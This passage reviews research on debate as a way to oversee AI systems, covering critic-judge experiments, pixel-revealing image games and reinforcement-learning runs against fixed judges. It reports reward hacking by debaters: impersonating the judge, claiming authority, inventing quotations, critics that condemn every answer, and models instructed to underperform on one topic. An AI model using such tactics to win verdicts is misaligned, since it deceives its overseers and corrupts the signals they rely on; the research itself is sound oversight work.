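The evidence for the critic's advantage is stronger than the evidence for the judge's checking. Replacing the judge in the larger Qwen pair with Qwen3.5-122B raised macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.81 but left it at about 0.84 in debate, so the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3. We would expect this if a judge with a critic can do about as well as the critic but no better.

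Whether the judge did its own checking is harder to measure. Claude Opus decided this by reading the verdicts, and no person checked a sample of its decisions. The rates in the table also cover only correct verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared cases where the critic was right with cases where it was wrong in *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post they rewrote in June 2026. For the judge in the larger Qwen pair, recall (the share of cases in a class that it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", although its prompt told it to check both sides.

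This is hard to reconcile with the second condition, because the same judge appeared to check its verdicts 97% of the time. The judge may have written out a check and still adopted the critic's conclusion. Or critics may tend to be wrong on the hardest problems, where the judge would have failed anyway. The researchers cite this selection effect as a reason not to compare the pairs with one another, and it also makes the drop within a pair hard to interpret.

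Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis, not an established law. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The pairs that gained also contained the most capable models, so general ability might explain the whole result. Each judge also came from the same model family as its critic. A commenter on the post noted that such a judge might find the critic's reasoning easier to follow, but might also share the critic's blind spots.

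### Do rebuttals help?

In these experiments, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, although the 2018 proposal relies on a long exchange of objections. For the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. For the Gemini pair, the later speeches changed one verdict out of 120. The smaller Qwen pair's verdicts were less stable. The later speeches led its judge to accept 104 answers it would otherwise have rejected and to reject 28 it would otherwise have accepted, but macro-F1 did not improve.

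The 2024 study also found no benefit from a second and third round, and Arnesen and colleagues found no benefit from replies in debates about stories. A developer who only wants labels for a fixed set of answers can therefore stop after one critique, which cost about a third as much as a full debate for the larger Qwen pair. Training might change this, because these debaters had never been trained against an opponent that exploited bad rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues make no claim about the speeches' value as training material.

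All of these debates were free-form, meaning the debaters could argue however they liked in ordinary prose. Theoretical work such as doubly-efficient debate instead specifies what each side must commit to and what the other may challenge. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026, Transactions on Machine Learning Research) studies the limits of the free-form approach.

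The critic's freedom to agree raises a more serious doubt about what the gains mean for debate. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 thought the set-up sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than a debate. A judge can do well by copying a critic that is trying to be right, but would do very badly by copying one in a zero-sum game, where the critic has a reason to object to everything. The researchers accept that their debates are not adversarial and plan to train models under both kinds of reward.

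### A test to run before relying on a judge

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before using debate to assign rewards. A developer could do this in five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, as similar as possible to the ones the judge will face, and have the stronger model answer them.
2. Show the judge each question and answer with no arguments, and measure its macro-F1.
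3. Have the critic classify the same answers, and measure its macro-F1.
4. Show the judge the critic's statement as well, and measure the judge's macro-F1 again.
5. Read a sample of the verdicts, including wrong ones, and count how often the judge did a check of its own.

If the critic is no better than the judge, the developer needs a better critic, and more rounds of argument are unlikely to help. If the critic is much better but the judge's score barely moves, the judge isn't using the critique, and a different prompt or model may fix that. If the judge's score rises to exactly the critic's level, the improvement is useful only while the critic can be trusted. The developer can test this reliance on the critic by giving the judge two critiques of the same answer, one sound and one with a planted error. Because the question is the same both times, its difficulty cannot explain a difference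 between the verdicts.

Debate should be compared with the judge alone, because consultancy can make a judge worse. Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. One of the five was the gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code. Its macro-F1 in mathematics was 0.75 with debate and 0.68 with consultancy, but the judge alone also scored 0.75. The consultant had misled the judge, and debate did better only because it avoided that harm. Because results differed between subjects, a pair that passes the test on mathematics still needs a separate test on code.

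The sample has to be fairly large. The 95% confidence interval for the Gemini pair's 14-point gain on 120 logic puzzles was 6 to 23 points, while the interval for a gain of the same size on 976 code problems was about 11 to 18. A developer who tests on only 50 questions could easily miss a useful improvement or find one that isn't real.

The answer key needs checking as well. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the answer. They later traced much of this to faulty tasks. An automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140. One task described a range of dates that included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should have produced ten entries, but the hidden test required nine.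 Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them.

For zero-sum training, the developer should repeat the fourth step with a critic that attacks every answer, and count how many correct answers the judge rejects. Code needs particular care because even critics that were free to agree objected to correct programs in 3% to 11% of all cases, often by tracing the program wrongly. On the logic puzzles, they objected to correct answers in under 2% of cases. A false trace looks convincing to a judge that cannot run the program, so letting the judge run it would remove much of the problem.

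No version of the test covers tasks without an answer key, such as assessing a research plan. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that a critic might help with these tasks by pointing out a hidden assumption or a confounding factor for the judge to examine.

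## Testing a learned judge against exact optimal play

The theory of debate assumes players who make the best possible moves, but nobody can calculate the best argument a language model could have made. When a debate between language models ends in a wrong verdict, the judge may be at fault, or the honest debater may have missed a better argument. Simple image games avoid this problem because the debaters only show the judge a few small pieces of a picture, and a computer can search the possible moves to find how the best debaters would play with that particular judge.

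### The 2018 digit game

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network that learned to name a digit from six pixels picked at random from its strokes. It named 59.4% of new digits correctly. A second judge, which saw only four pixels, named 48.2% correctly. The researchers then froze both judges.

In the game, two debaters see the whole picture. The honest one argues for the correct digit and the liar for a wrong one. They take turns revealing one pixel to the judge, and the debater whose digit the judge scores higher wins. The pixels are always genuine, so the liar can mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the liar tries to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing pixels along the bottom curve. The honest debater replies with pixels from the top right corner, where most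 6s have no ink.

Monte Carlo tree search chose the moves. It ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move and scored them with the real judge, so the play was close to optimal but not provably perfect. The liar tried all nine wrong digits on every picture and won if any of them fooled the judge.

| Pixels shown | Judge on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change digit | Honest player wins, liar commits to a digit |
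| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The best-known result, the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, compares two slightly different tasks. With random pixels, the judge has to score the right digit above all nine others at once. When the liar has committed to a digit, the honest player has to beat only that digit in each game and can choose pixels to do so. The version without commitment is a closer comparison, because any wrong guess by the judge counts as a win for the liar. In that version the gain is 15 points, about half as large. The rest of the gain comes from making the liar commit to one digit, which supports the rule that a debater may not switch arguments halfway.

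Debate removed most of the judge's errors. The liar won on 11.1% of pictures, compared with the 40.6% that the judge got wrong on random pixels. The lies that still worked were ones an expert opponent could not prevent. They clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the errors on random pixels were scattered.

The experiment compared debate only with random pixels. It had no consultancy condition, in which one player chooses all the pixels, so it could not show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

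### An adjustable amount of optimisation

A set of experiments in 2026 added consultancy and varied how hard the players optimised. The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each in an ordinary and a "whitened" version. Whitening gives every class the same average picture and the same correlations between pixels, so a simple linear classifier can do no better than chance. The judge saw four of the 36 cells in each picture, which makes 58,905 possible views. It was again a small network trained on random views.

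In consultancy, the proposer names a class and chooses all four cells. In debate, the proposer names a class, and then it and a critic reveal two cells each. The critic tries to lower the judge's probability for the proposer's class. Nobody tells the proposer to be honest or to lie. It names whichever class it expects the judge to score highest. There are so few possible views that a computer could work out exact optimal play against the frozen judge.

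The experimenters used quantilisation to weaken the players by a controlled amount. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for AI systems whose goals leave out something their designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action will take an action that scores highest by mistake. A quantiliser instead takes actions from a trusted source, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

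If a picture has 1,000 possible views and one of them makes the judge almost certain of a wrong class, a maximiser shows that view every time. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 views, so it shows the misleading one 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random choice. A quantiliser takes any action at most 1/q times as often as its trusted source (here, random choice), so its expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large. This bound is useful only if the trusted source's expected harm is low, and MIRI notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. The bound also weakens over several moves. If each of two moves can be ten times as likely as under random play, the pair can be a hundred times as likely.

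In the image games, the trusted source is a random choice of cells. The proposer's choice of class is never random, so at the weakest setting the proposer names the class with the highest average score over all possible views. This is the same as running the judge on every view and averaging its scores, with no skill in choosing evidence and no effective opponent.

### What the strongest players do to a frozen judge

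The table gives proposer accuracy, except in the second column, which gives the judge's accuracy on a single random view. In the last two columns, the players are at full strength and the debaters reveal one cell at a time.

| Pictures | Judge, one random view | Average of all views | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
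| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Consultancy accuracy fell on all six sets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, as the consultant went from its weakest to its strongest setting. Debate accuracy stayed within about four points of its starting value.

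A stronger consultant can give worse answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the picture is a 4. Averaged over all views, the judge gives 4 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.2, so the weakest consultant answers 4. But on one odd combination of cells, the judge gives 9 a probability of 0.999, and no view gets 4 above 0.99. The strongest consultant finds that combination and answers 9. In a debate, the proposer controls only two of the four cells, so the critic can prevent the combination by revealing other cells. The proposer then does better to name a digit that the judge will still favor after most of the critic's replies, which is usually the right one.

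Debate beat the strongest consultant by 4.8 to 22.9 points, but it had almost no lead over the average of all views. Even when the experimenters chose the best debater strength for each set of pictures, with both debaters equally strong, debate beat the average by less than one point on four of the six sets and by at most 2.9 points on the others. Nearly every picture contained good evidence that the debate did not bring out. When a selector that had seen a full-image classifier's answer chose the four cells to support it, the judge came within about 2.3 points of that classifier on every set, and the classifier was right on 99% of MNIST digits and 71% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

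This changes how to read an earlier result from a 2026 post. *My personal research agenda version 1* reported about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy in the same kind of game on MNIST, and took this as validating the set-up. In the table above, the gap between debate and consultancy is 4.9 points, of which 3.1 come from consultancy falling below the simple average and only 1.8 from debate rising above it.

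On five of the six sets, judge accuracy, unlike proposer accuracy, first rose as the consultant got stronger and fell only near full strength. On whitened MNIST, for example, it rose from 58% to 79% and then dropped to 72%, while the consultant's own accuracy fell from 95% to 72%. A moderately strong consultant shows the judge clearer evidence than random selection would, even as it begins to prefer answers that merely score well. A developer who monitored only judge accuracy would have seen steady improvement during most of the decline in the consultant's accuracy.

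A stronger critic made the proposer's answer slightly more accurate on most sets but made the judge less accurate, because half of the cells the judge saw came from the critic, which was trying to lower the judge's confidence in that answer.

### Judges that learn from the games

The frozen judges had learned from random views, so they treated carefully chosen cells as if they were random. The experimenters therefore trained new judges on the games. At each step, the players chose their best moves against the current judge, which then adjusted its scores towards the correct label. An exhaustive search after every adjustment would have taken too long, so the players searched 1,296 sampled plays per picture. For consultancy, that is about 2% of the possible views.

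In the more realistic version, the judge also saw which class the proposer had named. The table shows proposer accuracy, with a range for debate because the experimenters tried three scoring rules:

| Game | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, whitened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two cells per turn | 93.4–94.1% | 75.4–76.2% |
| Debate, one cell per turn | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

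Debate did about as well as consultancy when each player revealed both its cells at once, and clearly worse when the players took turns revealing one cell at a time. The experimenters found no clear explanation for that difference. In a smaller run on CIFAR-10, debate scored 46.0% and consultancy 44.9%, a difference they estimate is not statistically significant.

These judges had learned to agree with the proposer almost every time, so judge accuracy and proposer accuracy were practically identical in every game. The judge still influenced what the proposer said, because the proposer chose the claim that the judge scored highest. Training penalised the judge for trusting false claims, so a lie got a lower score whenever the visible cells showed it was false. The judge could therefore keep the proposer fairly honest without often rejecting its final claim, though a lie could still win when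 four cells were not enough to expose it.

The experimenters also shuffled the cells so that the judge could not tell which player had revealed which. This changed proposer accuracy by less than 2.5 points, and sometimes raised it, so the judge was making little use of the fact that the cells came from opposing players.

Knowing who had revealed each cell mattered more when the judge could not see the proposer's claim. In that version, shuffling this information lowered judge accuracy on MNIST from 92.3% to 87.0% with two cells per turn and from 85.2% to 73.7% with one. But consultancy reached 95.8% in the same version, and the judge may have used the information about who revealed each cell only to guess which digit the proposer was arguing for.

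With the frozen judge, stronger consultants had lowered accuracy, but retraining the judge reversed this effect. When each consultant had its own retrained judge, consultancy on whitened Fashion-MNIST was right 76.6% of the time with a consultant that searched 1,296 views and 73.6% with one that searched 324. On the same pictures, the frozen judge had been right 50.6% of the time in consultancy and 73.6% in debate, so retraining seems to have helped consultancy at least as much as adding a critic did. The comparison is rough, because the frozen judge faced an exhaustive search and the retrained judges only a sampled one, and their networks also differed.

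### Two ways for retraining to go wrong

The scoring rule can remove the debaters' reason to show anything useful. Under one of the three rules, the critic named a class straight after the proposer, and the players competed over the difference between the two classes' scores. The critic often did best by naming the same class, which fixed the difference at zero regardless of which cells the players revealed. With the claims hidden, judge accuracy on MNIST fell to about 58%, slightly below the level for random views, although the proposer's answers were still 89% to 94% correct. Making the critic name its class only after all the cells were visible raised judge accuracy to between 81% and 88%.

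The question the judge is trained on also matters. In another version, the judge learned to predict only whether the proposer's claim was correct, instead of giving a probability to each of the ten classes. Proposer accuracy dropped to about 10%, the level of guessing, for ten of the thirteen judges. The judges' training loss still fell steadily, so a developer watching only the loss would have had no warning. A likely reason for the drop is that once most claims are false, a judge can predict well by giving every claim a low probability of being correct, and its scores then no longer favour the truth.

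High accuracy does not prove that the evidence is informative. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that must tell boats from islands using one piece of each picture. Sea and sky appear in both kinds of picture. If a helpful selector always shows sea for boats and sky for islands, the classifier can learn this code and get every picture right, although a patch of sea is no evidence of a boat. An adversary can then fool the classifier by showing it sky from a picture of a boat.

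For this to work, the classifier has to judge each selector's evidence separately, without knowing who sent it. In a debate, the judge sees both sides' evidence together, and Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case in which the honest player and the judge can still use a code. Each item is a pair of neighbouring numbers, such as (3, 4) or (5, 4), and its class depends on whether the first number is the smaller or the larger. Each number in a given position occurs once in each class, so seeing it alone doesn't help to identify the class. Suppose the honest player always reveals the smaller number, and the judge always picks the largest pair that fits. For (3, 4), the honest player reveals the 3. The possible pairs are (3, 4) and (3, 2), and the judge correctly picks (3, 4). The opponent can reveal only the 3 or the 4, and neither changes the verdict. The judge is perfectly accurate because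 it knows the honest player's habit, but a person who saw only the 3 would learn nothing about the answer.

### Restraining the proposer or extending the judge's reach

A critic can make a proposer more accurate just by keeping the game away from the rare transcripts that the judge badly misjudges. The proposer then no longer gains from hacking the judge, so it gives the answers that the judge would have favoured anyway on ordinary evidence.

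Debate was meant to achieve more than this in the 2018 proposal. In the prime-counting example, the judge can check only one number at a time, but the debate lets it settle a count over a billion numbers. The critic enables the judge to reward a correct answer that it could not have verified from one side's evidence, however well it judged.

Debate's advantage over consultancy with a frozen judge fits either explanation, but two comparisons in the image games point towards restraint. Debate did little better than averaging the judge's opinion over random views, and its lead over consultancy disappeared once the judge had learned from the games. If the critic had been extending what the judge could assess, that lead should have survived the retraining, or even grown as the judge learned to use both sides' moves.

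Restraining the proposer is still useful because averaging may not work on real tasks. Averaging works in these games because random cells usually favour the right class, but random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about its plot. Other methods, such as weaker optimisation and a better-trained judge, can also restrain a proposer. A developer who sees debate beat consultancy under a frozen judge should try those before attributing the improvement to the structure of debate.

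Debate might still help judges answer questions beyond their own ability, despite the image results. The judges in those experiments were small networks that could see four cells, so their main limitation was missing information. The argument from complexity theory concerns a judge that has the relevant facts but too little computing power to work out what follows from them. Debaters can help such a judge by doing some of the reasoning in their arguments, but the players in these experiments could not argue. In a side experiment, they could attach a one-bit message with no preset meaning to each cell. The judges used the messages, but accuracy barely changed because the proposer's bits mostly repeated the class it had already named.

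All the retrained judges also learned from true labels, which a developer would not have for the questions debate is meant to settle. No people judged these games, so the experiments compare the model judge with the truth but not with human verdicts. A person shown the same pixels might not be misled by the 8s and 9s.

Disputes about pictures are also unusually easy to settle, because players can't lie about a revealed pixel. Irving and colleagues built a version for people, in which two players describe a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog and each may reveal one pixel. They found informally that lying was extremely difficult, but another person who played several times was less sure. A single pixel can show whether a spot is dark, but not whether the dark spot is a nose or a patch of fur, or that the animal has whiskers.

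## What language models learn when trained to win before a fixed judge

In the image games, a player could only choose which parts of a picture to reveal. A language model writes its own arguments, so training can teach it any way of writing that wins verdicts. Three experiments from 2026 kept the judge's weights fixed. Arcadia Alignment selected among responses that an untrained model had written, while Wells et al. and Kenton et al. trained their debaters with reinforcement learning.

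### Best-of-N as a preview of training

With best-of-N selection, a developer can calculate the effect of stronger optimisation from a single pool of N scored answers. Imagine drawing n answers from the pool at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If rank 1 is the lowest score and rank N the highest, the chance of keeping the answer with rank r is:

(r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n

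The first term is the chance that all n draws have rank r or lower. Subtracting the chance that they all rank below r leaves the chance that the best answer drawn has rank r. A larger n means stronger optimisation. With N = 50, the top answer is selected 2% of the time when n = 1 and 18% of the time when n = 10 (1 − 0.98^10).

Selecting the answer a judge scores highest can reduce accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, out of 50 answers, the five the judge scores highest are wrong, the next 20 are right, and the other 25 are wrong. A random answer is right 40% of the time. Selecting the highest-scored of n = 3 random answers raises accuracy to 60%, mostly by discarding wrong answers from the bottom 25. As n increases further, one of the top five wrong answers is more likely to be selected, so accuracy falls to 35% at n = 10 and 12% at n = 20, even though the judge's average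 score for the selected answer keeps rising.

Arcadia Alignment applied this to debates between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each question, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The main judge, a weaker open-weight model called Qwen3.6-35B, had to answer in one word whether the solution was correct, and its probability of answering "yes" was the score. The researchers applied the formula to the critiques first, reversing the ranking because a critic gains from low scores. This gave each solution an expected score against a critic of a chosen strength. They then applied the formula to the solutions.

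They could therefore vary the strength of each player separately without generating new text. But with rebuttals, the method took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, twice the cost Wells and colleagues estimated for an entire training run with a smaller model. Leaving out the rebuttals removes about 95% of the calls.

The main test used 28 questions on which Claude was usually wrong. On programming problems, optimising the proposer against the judge alone raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy. On visual puzzles, the same optimisation raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and on a set of formal proofs. A rebuttal helped further on the programming problems and puzzles, but lowered accuracy on the proofs. Letting the proposer think at greater length, to match the length of the debates, did not produce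 the same gains on the programming problems and puzzles, but it worked better than debate on the proofs.

Optimising the critic made almost no difference on average. According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, but picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from collecting several reviews of each solution, which doesn't require a critic optimised to win.

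The effect of a stronger critic also varied between questions. The stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where a critic could sometimes work out an input on which the program failed. One program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a centre with two endpoints, calculated the answer as 6 and noted that the formula also gave 6. The judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic gave the answer as 4, and the judge put the proposer's chance at zero.

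Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample, but both critiques were wrong. The walk takes one step to reach an endpoint and an average of four more to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The formula was wrong, so the judge's verdict was right, but the judge reached it because of a miscalculation. A critic trained on that verdict would learn to state a number confidently, whether or not the number was correct.

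Best-of-N also treats each question separately, whereas reinforcement learning changes one set of weights that the model uses on every question. With reinforcement learning, a trick that works on the judge everywhere can therefore spread from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect this spread.

### A critic that learned to condemn everything

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to play both proposer and critic in debates on competition mathematics. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They compared two lengths of debate with two setups that trained only the proposer, one using the judge's verdicts as the reward and the other using the answer key. The shorter debate ended after one critique, while the longer one added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

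Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four cases, most with the answer key and least with the judge alone, with both kinds of debate in between. These results come from a single random seed, though the researchers say their other runs were consistent with it. They put more work into the debate prompts than the proposer-only prompts, and did not test an untrained critic. They treat the result as an illustration rather than a measurement of how much debate helps.

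When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, the four curves were no longer clearly separate. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge does.

Meanwhile, the smaller judge's accuracy in the longer debates dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to approve of the solution in its first critique and then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The larger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

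The proposer can improve under such a judge because its training depends on relative scores. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each question and measured each proposer's reward against the average of the eight. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and the judge at first gives correct solutions 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3. The correct solutions earn 0.3 more than the average. Later, the harsh critic pushes the scores down to 0.2 and 0.1. The judge now rejects everything and is right only half the time, but the correct solutions still earn 0.05 more than the average, so training still favours them. If the critic pushed both scores to the same level, the proposer would learn nothing about which solutions were correct.

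### Debate that kept accuracy from falling

Kenton and colleagues trained a stronger model on harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to play both proposer and critic, with about half of each training batch for each role. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both debaters could reason privately before writing what the judge would read. The researchers set aside half of the problems for testing and used the answer key only to measure results, except in one run that trained the proposer on the key directly.

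At its peak, proposer accuracy on the test problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key. With one more decimal place, the share of the gap that debate closed is:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% comes from a gain of two percentage points and depends on a single run with the answer key. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the share would be 37% or 57%, respectively. The comparison with the no-critic baseline is stronger, with four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

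The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell, but with one, accuracy stayed near its highest value for the rest of training. A developer with an answer key could stop the critic-free run at its peak and lose only two points. Without a key, the developer would see only the rising scores and keep training past the peak.

To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the correct ones:

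(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

As in the F1 score, TP and FP count the correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, while FN and TN count the correct and wrong ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness scores about 0. The table shows an invented case with 75 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones:

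| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 70 | 10 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 74 | 23 | 76% | 0.17 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 | 1 | 44% | 0.24 |

When the proposer fools the judge, accuracy falls by only 9 points because most of the solutions the judge accepts are still correct, but the correlation falls by more than two thirds. The correlation also falls when the critic fools the judge into rejecting correct solutions, so it can be used to detect judge hacking by either side. In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily without a critic and took much longer to fall with one.

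Without a critic, the proposer learned to hack the judge by claiming authority, skipping difficult steps, declaring problems faulty and inserting remarks written as if they came from the judge or the opponent. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

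With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty, but it didn't develop the other habits. The critic mostly pointed out missing steps and unjustified claims, which convinced the judge, or quibbled over the wording of the problem, which rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to.

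Another run used only a fifth of the training problems. Gains from training on the answer key then carried over much less well to the test problems, but the ability to win over the judge carried over almost as well as before. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to certain problems. If so, even a few training questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model a habit it uses everywhere.

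### Shorter critiques and weaker judges

The good results depended on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which the researchers enforced by reducing the reward for longer ones. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the paper that proposer accuracy collapsed in the early runs without a limit. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve problems itself and had to rely on the debaters. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge faster than it hacked the normal one. A critic slowed the decline in proposer accuracy, and a rebuttal by the proposer slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to what a single critique had achieved with the normal judge.

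In the experiments with untrained debaters described earlier, later speeches rarely improved the verdict. The weakened judge may have benefited from them because the trained critic had learned to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. A rebuttal lets the proposer answer such claims. The proposer's rebuttals also became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had read one. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

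Kenton and colleagues also tried three other ways of restraining the proposer:

- Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, since the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness.
- Making the proposer write short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the later decline was steeper.
- Adding a critic that did not train along with the proposer worked no better than having no critic, at least in preliminary runs.

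The result with the untrained critic seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic is nearly as good as an optimised one. The difference may lie in how long the proposer has to adapt. Selection among 50 existing solutions gives the proposer few chances to find one that the critic handles badly. Over a long training run, it can learn which errors a fixed critic never catches, and so exploit the critic and judge together as it would a fixed judge alone. The untrained critics were also separate models used through an API, so training was not the only difference between the critics being compared.

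### Debaters with instructions to mislead

To test whether debate training can correct bad behaviour, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to about the same peak, and by the end of training it ignored the instruction. This happened with and without a critic, but only debate protected the judge from later hacking. In one version with the weakened judge, the critic was also told to mislead. It kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge performed worse, but the proposer's accuracy still recovered.

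The instruction covered every problem, so the model had many opportunities to unlearn it. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested a model instructed to underperform on only one topic. They first taught Qwen3-30B to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly in all subjects. During debate training, they prompted it to keep answering wrongly on health questions, about 14% of the total, and to answer the rest normally. Accuracy recovered well on the other subjects but much more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed the recovery further.

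The debaters underperformed clumsily and the judge usually penalised them for it, but the instruction stopped improvements on other subjects from carrying over to health. When Brown and colleagues made half of the training questions about health, both groups recovered at the same rate. When they removed the instruction, training only on other subjects restored accuracy on health almost completely. Training with a judge that catches misbehaviour can therefore leave most of it in place on topics that rarely come up in training.

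In a separate experiment, researchers trained a critic that had previously learned to accept false health claims despite knowing the right answers. At first it caught only 8% of these claims. It improved more slowly with weaker judges, and even with a judge that penalised every miss, it was still improving after more than 6,000 training steps.

### Why the two experiments disagree about the judge

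Wells and colleagues found that debate training made the judge worse, while Kenton and colleagues found that it protected the judge, but they made different comparisons. Wells and colleagues measured how much the judge declined during debate training. Kenton and colleagues compared the judge in debate training with the judge in training without a critic, where the proposer learned to hack the judge. The critic and the proposer can both harm the judge, and the effect of debate depends on which does more damage.

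The experiments also differed in several other ways:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Longest critique | 768 tokens (over 500 words) | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal |
| Judge's performance with debate | Fell sharply in longer debates | Held up much longer than without a critic |
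| Proposer accuracy with debate | Rose | Rose, then levelled off |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the role of problem difficulty, arguing that the Qwen model had already mastered most of its problems and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to make room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic often has no real error to point out and can win only by misleading the judge. On harder problems, a critic can win more often by finding real errors.

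Critique length probably matters more. The early runs without a word limit produced the same kind of critic that Wells and colleagues saw, even though the problems were hard and the models stronger. Judge quality matters too, because short critiques easily swayed the weakened Gemini judge. Having the last word cannot be the whole explanation, since the critic also had it in the main Gemini experiment, where the judge remained reliable.

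The question put to the judge may also have contributed. Wells and colleagues asked whether the proposed solution was valid, and their critic often objected that it was not a complete proof. That objection carries less weight with the Gemini judge, which was told to consider only whether the final answer was correct.

A direct test would repeat the Qwen experiment with critiques of at most 100 words, then with a better judge. Until someone runs it, the explanation rests on comparisons between experiments that differ in many ways. Carro and colleagues, who cite both studies, still regard preventing judge exploitation as an open problem.

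### Does a misled judge matter if the answers improve?

Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the facts, because only the proposer's first answer matters after training. On this view, the critic may even lie, as long as the pressure it creates makes the proposer's answers more accurate. Arcadia Alignment adds that proposer accuracy can rise even if judge accuracy doesn't, since an imperfect reward can still improve a model if it pushes the model toward accurate answers on average.

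The results partly support this. In the Qwen experiment, proposer accuracy rose even as the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the Gemini experiment, accuracy recovered even though the critic was instructed to mislead. In both cases, the judge must still have scored correct solutions above wrong ones often enough for accuracy to improve.

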